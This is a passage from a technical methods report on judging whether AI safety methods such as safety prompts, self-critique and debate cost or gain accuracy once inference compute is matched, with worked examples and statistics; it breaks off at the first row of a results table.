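The total effect also depends on what the baseline does when left alone, which is an arbitrary choice. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from a prompt to reason step by step, compared with two baselines. In one, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

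Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of the maths questions even when asked to answer directly. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score by 2.7 points over the baseline in which it was asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over the one in which it was forced to. On each of three benchmarks, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of model pairs. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons, and the baseline was free to reason in 16 of them. A safety prompt that works by getting the model to reason could likewise have a large total effect on a model that normally answers at once, and almost none on a model that reasons anyway.

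Even if the baseline had been allowed the extra tokens, it might not have used them, and this is still an argument for the total effect. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on a medium reasoning setting used between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7–20% of what they were allowed, so raising the limit for such a model would do nothing. A researcher who objects that the baseline could have had the same tokens has to find a way for it to use them, if necessary on several attempts instead of one. Until then, the total effect is a fair description of the product but poor evidence for a negative tax.

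### Why answers of equal length are not comparable

A researcher who has already run both arms may be tempted to take the shortcut of comparing only answers that happen to be equally long. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the safety prompt makes the model write 900 tokens on every question but changes nothing else.

| Questions | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, safety prompt | Accuracy in both arms |
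|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 300 | 900 | 90% |
| Hard half | 900 | 900 | 40% |

Both arms score 65%, so the total effect is zero. The fixed-budget effect is also zero, because answer length makes no difference here. But if the researcher keeps only the 900-token answers, the prompt appears to add 25 points, because the safety arm still includes every question and scores 65%, while the baseline includes only the hard ones and scores 40%.

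Adding length to a regression produces the same false gain of 25 points. Baseline accuracy falls by 50 points between 300 and 900 tokens, and the regression attributes that fall to length, so it predicts 40% accuracy for a baseline that writes 900 tokens. Difficulty confounds the relationship between length and accuracy, so adjusting for length but not difficulty biases a comparison that was sound before.

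*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) describes this mistake in political science. In its example, a school randomly assigns pupils to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. The class also raises interest in politics. If a researcher compares only pupils whose interest is low afterwards, those who took the class are the ones whose interest stayed low despite it. They probably come from poorer families and were already less likely to vote, so a class that worked can look harmful. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading journals had adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have changed.

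The results from Nie and colleagues show the same problem in real data. With reasoning on and a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its answers, and 99.0% of those were right. Only 31.8% of the answers that hit the limit were right. A researcher who discarded the unfinished answers would conclude that accuracy was about six points higher with reasoning than the 93.1% without it, when it was 36 points lower.

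Comparing the two arms question by question solves the problem in the invented example, where only difficulty varies. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) similarly collects 16 traces per question and compares each with that question's average. But attempts at one question also differ from each other. According to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models think longer about harder questions, yet among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones are more often right. A model that starts an attempt badly may write more and still get the answer wrong.

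Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found support for that explanation. For the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. The relationship nearly disappeared when they compared pairs of attempts at the same question that followed the same plan, with one attempt at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

A long answer is also a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to 500 competition maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time at moderate lengths but only 44.4% of the time in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. Safety training might change how strongly length signals error, so that a 900-token answer would suggest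 a mistake before training but be routine afterwards.

Researchers can test the effect of length by assigning response lengths and analysing the results by assigned length, whether or not the model kept to it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) did this after abandoning a statistical adjustment for length. Training the model in a new response style had changed how often a detector found certain disclosures in its answers. The researchers told three versions of the model to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and varying the assigned length reproduced most of the change. They concluded that length was enough to produce most of the change, but did not conclude that the training had worked through length. Similarly, extra tokens might be able to produce a safety method's gain even if the gain actually came from something else.

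### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Sometimes a researcher can't run the models again and has only their finished answers. The best-known attempt to estimate a fixed-budget effect from such data is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a baseline model's. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response. Because the judge favours long responses, Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length.

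They fit a regression for the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL ÷ σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the general quality of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their responses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so further length adds little once a response is much longer. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. In the notation above, the choice of model is S and the length is B, fixed at the baseline's length. The regression predicts the result at equal length,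 whereas an experiment would measure it.

The correction made win rates much less sensitive to response length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own normal responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the correlation between win rates and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07).

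The corrected figure is a fixed-budget effect only if several conditions hold. The first is that a model's longer responses are no better or worse than its shorter ones, apart from the length itself and the difficulty of the instruction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's verdicts can't establish this. In their model, each response has its own unknown quality θᵢ and a length score xᵢ, and the judge has a bias c towards length. Replacing θᵢ with θᵢ + δxᵢ and c with c − δ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so any amount of apparent bias could instead be real quality.

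Dubois and colleagues can estimate φ because they give each model one quality score, adjusted for the instruction, instead of scoring each response separately. But this assumes the answer to the problem Xu and colleagues raise. Xu and colleagues solve it by showing the judge the same content written at two lengths, so that quality is equal by design.

The data must also include responses of comparable length from both models. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model whose responses grew by 1,883 characters on average after training. Its length-controlled win rate rose by seven points, which seemed too much given its results on questions with known answers. If such a model hardly ever writes responses as short as the baseline's, their quality has to be extrapolated from longer ones. The paper suggests prompting the model for shorter and longer answers,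 which would allow quality to be measured directly at those lengths.

Dubois and colleagues deliberately reproduced the problem of the 900-token answers by exploiting the regression. They cut GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short responses were now always bad, so the regression attributed their poor quality to length and predicted that the model would do well at normal length. This correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

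*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that, even with the penalty in place, one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a longer response can include more useful material.

AlpacaEval's length adjustment is also difficult to carry over to reasoning traces, because it assumes that length misleads the judge. On a maths problem with a known answer, extra working can lead the model to the right answer but can't mislead the scorer. Removing the contribution of length from a maths score therefore removes real ability, which is sensible when testing a mechanism but doesn't correct a bias.

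### Two hard cases

The definitions are easiest to test on methods that affect scores through the tokens the model writes. The two cases below use invented scores. In both, the model writes 500 tokens per problem without the method and 800 with it, unless the researcher sets the number.

| Method | Baseline at 500 | Baseline at 800 | Method at 500 | Method at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only makes the model think longer | 60 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
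| Makes long thinking more productive | 60 | 61 | 60 | 65 |

The method that only lengthens thinking has a total effect of 3 points and a fixed-budget effect of zero at either budget. A buyer should count the 3 points because the product does improve, but a researcher should conclude that the safety content contributed nothing beyond the length. If the developer has another way to get 800 useful tokens out of the model, the gain over the best alternative is at most zero. But if every other instruction to think longer fails, the safety prompt is the only known way to gain those 3 points through longer thinking, and it deserves some credit as a technique.

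The method that makes long thinking more productive has a total effect of 65 − 60 = 5 points. Its fixed-budget effect is 4 points at 800 tokens but zero at 500, the baseline's usual length, so a researcher who tested only at 500 would dismiss a method that works. Pearl describes a similar case in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Holding aspirin at zero, its untreated level, makes the drug look useless.

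Subtracting the fixed-budget effect from the total effect doesn't reliably isolate the part due to extra tokens. In the example, the remainder is 5 points using the effect at 500 tokens but 1 point using the effect at 800. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) warns that this subtraction doesn't generally yield an indirect effect when the treatment and the mediator interact, and *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) likewise notes that controlled direct effects have no matching indirect effects. Here, extra tokens alone add 1 point, the method alone adds nothing, and the other 4 points appear only when the two are combined.

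Pearl's alternative is the natural direct effect, which is the effect of applying the treatment while keeping the mediator at the level each individual would have had without it. This is hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated under the same conditions. A language model, however, can attempt the same question again with no memory of the first attempt. A researcher could record how many tokens the baseline uses on each question and hold the safety run to that number, although cutting a trace short may itself hurt performance. For the method that makes long thinking more productive, the natural direct effect would be zero because the method never gets the tokens it needs. The fixed-budget effect at 800 tokens better measures what that method can do.

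A method can really improve on its baseline and still be a worse use of tokens than an alternative. Suppose the method solves 65 problems and the baseline solves 61 when both think for 800 tokens per problem. A vote over shorter answers, using the same 800 tokens per problem, might solve 66.

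## Building a matched-compute comparison

The safety method and the vote in the last example each used 800 tokens per problem, so it was easy to treat their compute as equal. Real methods are harder to compare. One may add a long policy to the prompt and another may call a second model to check the answer, so two methods that match in one unit of compute can differ widely in another.

### Choosing a unit

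The simplest unit of inference compute is the generated token. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts the tokens a model generates across all its calls for a question, including critiques and checks that never appear in the final answer. Mirzaei prefers this to running time, which depends on the hardware and on how much of the work runs in parallel. The count also has to include reasoning that the provider hides from the user. In a test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), hidden reasoning made up 82% of a Gemini model's output.

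Counting only generated tokens leaves out everything the model reads. One method in Mirzaei's study has the model write eight solutions and then reread all eight to pick the best. It read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a majority vote over repeated samples, so an output-only count understates the compute it uses. When Mirzaei counted input as well, the method's deficit against voting grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model on grade-school maths. Similarly, a 2,000-token safety policy in the prompt adds nothing to the generated tokens, although the model has to process it for every question.

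Counting every input token in full can overstate how much compute a method uses. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have meant counting duplicated prompts against their multi-agent system. They matched generated tokens instead and reported the rest separately. Providers can also store, or cache, input they have already processed and charge less when it is reused. Applying the full price to cached input would have overstated the cost of Yang and Shi's Gemini agent by 42%. A safety policy that is identical in every request is easy to cache, so researchers should report cached and uncached input separately.

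Model calls are easy to count but measure compute poorly, because one call may produce ten tokens and another ten thousand. Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, are a better unit when the two arms use different models. Suppose a monitor with 8 billion parameters reads everything that a model with 70 billion parameters reads and writes. The monitor generates almost no text, but it adds about 11% (8 ÷ 70) to the computation.

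FLOPs also matter when a method changes the compute used per token. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) studied "loops", which pass each token through some of a model's layers more than once. Repeating m of a model's N layers multiplies the compute per token by about (N + m) ÷ N, which was 1.25 to 1.29 for their models, so two arms with equal token counts would have used unequal compute. They calculated the compute for an answer by multiplying the total number of prompt and generated tokens by the FLOPs per token.

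Price combines input, output and model size into the one number a customer pays, but it also includes discounts and profit margins, which change for reasons unrelated to the method. Latency, the time a user waits, depends on how much work can run in parallel. Three samples generated at once take about as long as one, so matching latency could give the baseline far more compute than the method. On the hardware Sukthanker and Cameron used, a model with 4 billion parameters took only 1.4 times as long per token as one with 0.8 billion.

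No single unit covers all inference compute. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for evaluating teams of AI agents, recommends recording six quantities: reasoning tokens, total tokens, price, latency, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Researchers should choose which to match before seeing the results, compare each quantity separately, and leave unmeasured ones blank.

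An exact match isn't always necessary. For a claimed gain, PACE requires a baseline that used at least as much of every matched resource as the method did. A baseline that did at least as well as the method while using no more of any matched resource is enough to rule a gain out.

*EcoAlign* (2025) presents a method for aligning models that handle images and text. The method raised the average safety score from 55.2 to 91.8 and the average usefulness score from 70.4 to 85.8, at 31.9 times the price of a standard response. A search method called GoT scored 77.2 for usefulness at 36.7 times the standard price, which supports a gain over GoT at equal price. Best-of-5 sampling scored 73.9 for usefulness but cost only 5.6 times as much as a standard response, so we don't know whether EcoAlign would beat sampling at equal price.

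### Whether to count training

None of these units includes training compute, so researchers have to state whether they count it. A developer pays for training once and for inference on every request, which is a good reason to count them separately. But if a safety method trains the model, some of the gain may come from the additional training, so the baseline should get the same amount of training without the safety content.

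Sukthanker and Cameron paired each looped model with an unlooped twin trained on the same batches of data in the same order. When only the 0.8-billion-parameter twin got three times the fine-tuning data, it scored 60.1%, beating the looped model's 56.5%. When the looped model got the same extra data, it scored 64.1% and was ahead again. Unequal training can therefore hide a method's gain or create an apparent one, depending on which model trains for longer.

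### A shared cap

The simplest way to match compute is to give every method the same maximum number of tokens or calls per question, then compare the scores. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) took this approach in an early comparison of seven prompting strategies. According to Mirzaei, its limit was 20 calls or 10,000 tokens, counting input and output.

A token cap limits compute but doesn't equalise it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) allowed Claude Opus 5 either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. When writing its first programs, the model used a median of 17,800 tokens per session under the larger budget and 18,600 under the smaller one. The cap applied to each request separately, and the model rarely came close to it. Its median was about 400 thinking tokens per turn in both conditions. The researchers therefore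 treated the runs as repeated samples of one condition.

Researchers should match the compute each method actually used, but this isn't always possible with commercial models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched requested thinking budgets instead because it found the provider's token counts unreliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, doubling the requested budget from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens raised one of the paper's own token counts only from 1,057 to 1,267. Matching requested budgets shows which system does better at a given setting, but it's weak evidence about which uses compute better.

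### The same budget forced on both arms

A stricter design uses budget forcing to hold both arms to the same number of tokens. The software ends the reasoning shortly before the budget runs out to leave room for an answer. The difference in scores is the fixed-budget effect at that budget.

Sukthanker and Cameron's results show why both arms need budget forcing. Their smallest model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, finishing only 72% of its answers on GSM8K and 44% on MATH-500. When they used budget forcing to end its reasoning 512 tokens before the limit, it finished 97% and 73%. Its average accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, above the looped model's 48% without budget forcing, and it used slightly less compute than before.

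The table gives average accuracy on the two benchmarks from two training runs, with the same token limit for both models. The apparent effect of the loop depends on which model gets budget forcing.

| Budget forcing applied to | Without the loop | With the loop | Apparent effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 43.9% | 48.2% | +4.3 points |
| Only the model without the loop | 54.2% | 48.2% | −6.0 points |
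| Only the model with the loop | 43.9% | 56.5% | +12.6 points |
| Both models | 54.2% | 56.5% | +2.3 points |

These comparisons still give the looped model more compute, because each of its tokens uses more. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore also compared it with the ordinary model's best result at any token budget that used no more compute than the looped model. Across four training runs, with budget forcing on both models, the looped model led by 57.3% to 54.8%. The lead came from GSM8K and was absent on MATH-500. In a check on one training run that reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512, the looped model had no significant lead at the default budget but still led at larger ones. It had no significant advantage at 4 and 9 billion parameters.

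A safety method could benefit in the same way. If its training happens to teach a model to stop repeating itself, the score will rise under a tight token limit even if the model is no better at the problems. The researcher should report the share of finished answers in each arm and count unfinished ones as wrong instead of discarding them. If the shares differ, the researcher can apply budget forcing to both arms or repeat the test with a higher limit.

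### Voting at the method's own cost

Forcing a budget works best for methods that produce a single trace. For a method that makes several calls, the researcher can let it run normally, measure the compute it uses, and calculate what a vote over ordinary samples would have scored with the same compute.

Mirzaei estimates the baseline's accuracy at each method's token use without running a new experiment for every method. The model first answers each question 16 times. To score a vote over three samples, Mirzaei draws three of the 16 at random, takes the most common answer, adds up the three samples' tokens, and averages the results over 200 draws. Repeating this for other numbers of samples gives a curve of accuracy against tokens used. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, the curve rose from 70.1% at 297 tokens to 80.9% at 4,749. Each method's average token use usually falls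 between two points on the curve, so Mirzaei draws a straight line between them to estimate the baseline's score there.

A straight line between two points on a flattening curve lies slightly below the curve, so this estimate gives the tested method a small advantage. Extrapolating past the end of the curve is riskier. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a debate between copies of a model that used 19,571 tokens per question, while all 16 baseline samples together used 13,982. Extending the pool to 24 samples gave the baseline at least as many tokens as the debate.

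Sampling settings can also differ between the arms. Voting needs varied answers, so researchers raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Many other methods run at temperature zero. Mirzaei measured the effect of temperature on single answers. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.3% at temperature zero and 55.7% at 0.7, with almost equal token counts. In the other five combinations of model and benchmark, the difference was between −1.5 and +3.2 points, so the 5.6-point gap may be partly noise. A method run at temperature zero could still gain several points over a sampled baseline from the temperature difference alone, so the researcher should report the single-answer comparison alongside the vote.

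Compute rarely matches exactly, and researchers should say how close the match was. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) counted input and output tokens over every call, including calls whose results the method later discarded. Its four configurations of GPT-4o-mini used between 238,000 and 242,000 tokens per task, a difference of less than 2%. The paper described one configuration of another model as "budget-calibrated" because the match was less exact.

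A baseline that uses too much compute is also misleading. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) proposed a way to decide which of a model's answers to trust. The method used about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth of what a vote over 40 samples used. A vote over five samples would also use about 1,500 tokens, and Zhao reports that votes over three or five samples could be slightly more accurate than the method on the same share of questions. Comparing the method only with the 40-sample vote would have hidden this alternative.

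### Whole accuracy-against-cost curves

The most informative design runs both arms at several budgets and plots accuracy against the compute actually used. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain at equal compute. The horizontal distance shows how much more compute one arm needs to reach the same score as the other, which gives the compute-equivalent tax. The curves can also show when a method helps only at large budgets, as in the earlier example.

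Sukthanker and Cameron ran each model at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its default token budget. The looped curve was higher throughout for the smallest model, but the looped and ordinary curves overlapped for the larger models. They acknowledge that they gave the ordinary models a small advantage by using the test questions to select the best baseline within the compute budget.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) measures the horizontal distance. It divides the tokens a new vote-weighting method needs to reach a target accuracy by the tokens ordinary majority voting needs. The targets lie 75%, 90% and 99% of the way from single-attempt accuracy to the highest accuracy that ordinary voting reaches. In one case the ratio was about 0.05, which for a safety method would be a compute-equivalent tax of 100 × (0.05 − 1) = −95%.

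Such ratios can look dramatic because voting curves are nearly flat at the top, where gaining a fraction of a point in accuracy may take thousands of tokens. A small error in either curve therefore changes the ratio a lot. The paper also marks cases where the new method never reaches the target. A safety method that permanently lowers a model's best score has no finite compute-equivalent tax at the old score, because no amount of extra compute would restore that score.

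### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a safety prompt on 500 questions with two possible answers each. Without the prompt, the model writes 300 tokens per question and gets 60% right. The invented figures below assume that the model is equally likely to get each question right and that its errors are independent, so the voting scores can be calculated with the majority-vote formula given earlier.

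| Arm | Generated tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one sample | 300 | 60.0% |
| Safety prompt | 900 | 66.0% |
| Baseline, vote over three samples | 900 | 64.8% |
| Baseline, vote over five samples | 1,500 | 68.3% |

The raw gain is 66.0 − 60.0 = 6.0 points. The matched gain, against the baseline that also uses 900 tokens, is 66.0 − 64.8 = 1.2 points.

To find the margin of error, the researcher compares the two arms question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

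SE = √(Var(d) ÷ n),

where d is the difference between the two arms' scores on one question and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 × SE. When each answer is simply right or wrong, d is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is the share of questions on which only one arm is right, minus the square of the average difference.

Suppose exactly one arm is right on 100 of the 500 questions, or 20%. In the matched comparison, the safety prompt is right on 53 of these and the vote on 47. The variance is 0.2 − 0.012² ≈ 0.2, the standard error is √(0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02, and the margin is about 3.9 points. Assuming the same 20% for the raw comparison gives almost the same margin. The raw gain is therefore between 2.1 and 9.9 points, which excludes zero, but the matched gain is between −2.7 and 5.1 points, so it could be zero. The researcher has good evidence that the model scores higher with the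 safety prompt, but not that the prompt makes better use of 900 tokens than voting does.

For the compute-equivalent tax, the researcher finds how many tokens the baseline needs for 66%. That score lies about 35% of the way from the three-sample vote to the five-sample vote, so the cost is roughly 900 + 0.35 × 600, or about 1,108 tokens before rounding. A real procedure would achieve this on average: pick 35% of the questions at random, vote over five samples on those, and vote over three on the rest. The tax is

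100 × (900 ÷ 1,108 − 1) ≈ −19%.

The margin of error makes this figure much less impressive. If the safety prompt were really 2.7 points worse than the three-sample vote, the baseline could match it with about 560 tokens, and the tax would be about +61%. If it were 5.1 points better, the baseline would need about 1,860 tokens, and the tax would be about −52%. This range still leaves out uncertainty in the baseline's curve, which a researcher with real data can include by resampling the questions many times and recalculating both the curve and the tax each time.

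The choice of compute unit can also change the result. Suppose each question is 100 tokens long and the safety prompt adds 2,000. Counting input and output tokens equally, the safety arm uses 3,000 tokens and each baseline sample uses 400. Seven baseline samples fit within 3,000 tokens, and they score 71.0%, 5.0 points above the safety arm. If the provider caches the safety prompt so that it adds almost nothing to the count, the safety arm uses 1,000 tokens, equivalent to about two and a half baseline samples, and the comparison is again close to the one in the table.

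### Statistics and repeated testing

Comparing the two arms question by question reduces the margin for the matched gain from about 5.9 points to 3.9. The larger figure is what the researcher would get by treating the two arms' scores as coming from different sets of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when only the overall scores are available. On many benchmarks, the variance of d is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 66% accuracy and 500 questions, this gives a margin of about 4.2 points.

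Even with paired comparisons, detecting small gains requires very large tests. If 20% of the answers still differed, a test would need about 10,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. Researchers can calculate the number of questions they need before they start, for example with a function in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models.

Repeating each question is often a more efficient way to get precision. Noise comes both from the choice of questions and from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang found that when two models are compared, the variation in answers is usually the larger source. On HumanEval, with 164 questions and an accuracy of 50%, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and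 also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated answers can reduce the variance of a score only so far, because some of it comes from the choice of questions. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions, a second answer to each reduces the variance by a third, and no number of further answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeated answers also don't count as new questions, so the researcher should average them within each question before calculating the standard error. The calculation should also group related questions, such as translations of the same problem. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error three times as large.

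Testing many methods or benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. The Holm correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ m, the next below 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. Either correction should cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. In Mirzaei's study, ten differences were significant when the correction was applied separately to each combination of model and benchmark, but only two were when it was applied to all 36 comparisons together.

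A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To show that two arms are practically equal, the researcher has to state in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant. Sukthanker and Cameron called two models equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within two points of zero. In the worked example, that interval runs from about −2.1 to 4.5 points, so the data show neither a gain nor equivalence.

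### Equal effort on both arms

A researcher who tries ten wordings of a safety prompt and reports the best one will probably find a gain even if the wording makes no difference. The researcher should try the same number of variations on the baseline's prompt, temperature and token limit, and choose among them using questions that are not in the final comparison.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 agent-team designs, none of which had a real advantage. Failing to account for the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time, and a stricter procedure reduced this to 2.0%. Mirzaei avoided the problem by fixing every method's settings in advance, though this may have kept some methods from performing at their best. If a developer has already tuned a safety method, it is fairer to tune the baseline equally hard.

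### Writing and agent work

Majority voting only works when separate samples can give the same answer, so a baseline for tasks like essay writing needs another way to turn several samples into one response. One option in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's framework is to generate several responses independently, then have the model read them all and select or combine them in a final call. The tokens used in that call count towards the total. Another option is to pick the response most similar to all the others, which avoids the extra call but may select a bland response over an unusually good one.

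A baseline that samples several answers is weak if it selects poorly among them. In Mirzaei's study, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters picked worse maths answers from their own samples than they would have by taking the most common answer. That method isn't available for essays. A researcher could therefore report results for more than one selection rule, along with the average score of a single sample. If the safety method uses an outside tool to check its work, the baseline should have the same tool.

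Agents raise a further difficulty because their actions change their environment. An agent that has cancelled a customer's booking can't make four more attempts and take a vote. If the test environment can be reset, the researcher can run several attempts in separate copies and let a checker choose one, as long as the checker would also be available in real use. Otherwise, the natural baseline is a single agent with a larger compute budget.

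Yang and Shi designed a token budget for customer-service conversations in which one model played the customer and either a single agent or a team of three handled the request. For each combination of model and task, they first ran the single agent without a limit and found the number of generated tokens that three-quarters of its conversations stayed within. They allowed the team four times that number, the smallest multiple that would not have stopped the single agent in any of those runs. The three agents shared this budget, which included their hidden reasoning and messages to each other but not the simulated customer's tokens. When the budget was nearly used up, the software prompted the team to finish.

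This is a generous ceiling but not an exact match, since the team typically used about three to six times as many tokens as the single agent. Where the single agent wins with fewer tokens, the result rules out a gain from the team at that budget. If the team had won, the single agent would have needed to be rerun with more compute.

Yang and Shi also recorded conversations that ran out of budget separately from those in which the agent failed to act. For one model helping customers fix their phone service, 68% of the team's conversations ran out of budget. None of these succeeded, compared with a third of the conversations that finished. The budget limit alone could cause such a low score, so they removed it for three other combinations of model and task. In those, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

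## Self-critique, reflection and debate re-tested at equal cost

In self-critique, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In debate, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Developers use or propose both for safety. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own outputs against written principles, in 2022. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says the reasoning method Self-Refine built on Constitutional AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

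Researchers have also credited both procedures with better answers on maths and general knowledge, which would make them candidates for a negative alignment tax. But both use many more tokens. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting turn one model call into seven, and the same seven calls could instead be used to generate seven separate answers and take a vote.

Most of the tests below ask the model to look for mistakes, not harms, so they test the procedure without its safety content. If checking a maths solution for mistakes is a worse use of tokens than trying the problem again, checking it for harms is unlikely to be a better one.

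### Early tests

Several early reports of successful self-correction used the answer key to stop the model from revising once an answer was correct. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the gains under this rule. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the GSM8K maths problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This scoring is close to pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

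When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, two rounds of self-correction lowered its scores to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues think the drop on CommonSenseQA was so large because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems may push it towards one of them.

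They also found a gain that came from a weak first prompt. In a writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt included the requirement, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%. A safety critique could produce the same kind of false gain if it repeats or clarifies the task.

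Huang and colleagues tested debate by having three copies of GPT-3.5 answer the GSM8K problems and revise their answers twice. The debate scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A vote over nine independent responses, the same number the debate used, scored 88.2%.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* extended the comparison in 2024 to more methods and datasets, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under a shared cap on calls and tokens, voting matched or beat debate on all five main datasets. It also matched or beat Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. In the first round, a six-agent debate is identical to a six-sample vote. After that, the agents' answers became more alike, and the debate gained less from each further call than voting did.

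The audit also measured how well GPT-4 could judge answers. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.2% of the correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of the incorrect ones. Reflexion did beat voting when the answer key replaced the model's own judgement. Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, also beat voting, by a wide margin, on a number puzzle with GPT-4, though not with GPT-3.5.

These results are useful as history, but they are weak evidence about any particular method. The audit used 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that a 95% interval would have extended 3 to 8 points on either side of each difference, and many of the differences were smaller than that.

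### Mirzaei's 36 comparisons

In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with proper statistics, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and four of them on the 7-billion-parameter model, for 36 comparisons across the two datasets. No method had access to the correct answers. The baseline was a majority vote that used as many generated tokens as the method actually used.

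The table gives each method's accuracy minus the vote's, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark.

| Method (model calls per question) | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (1) | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
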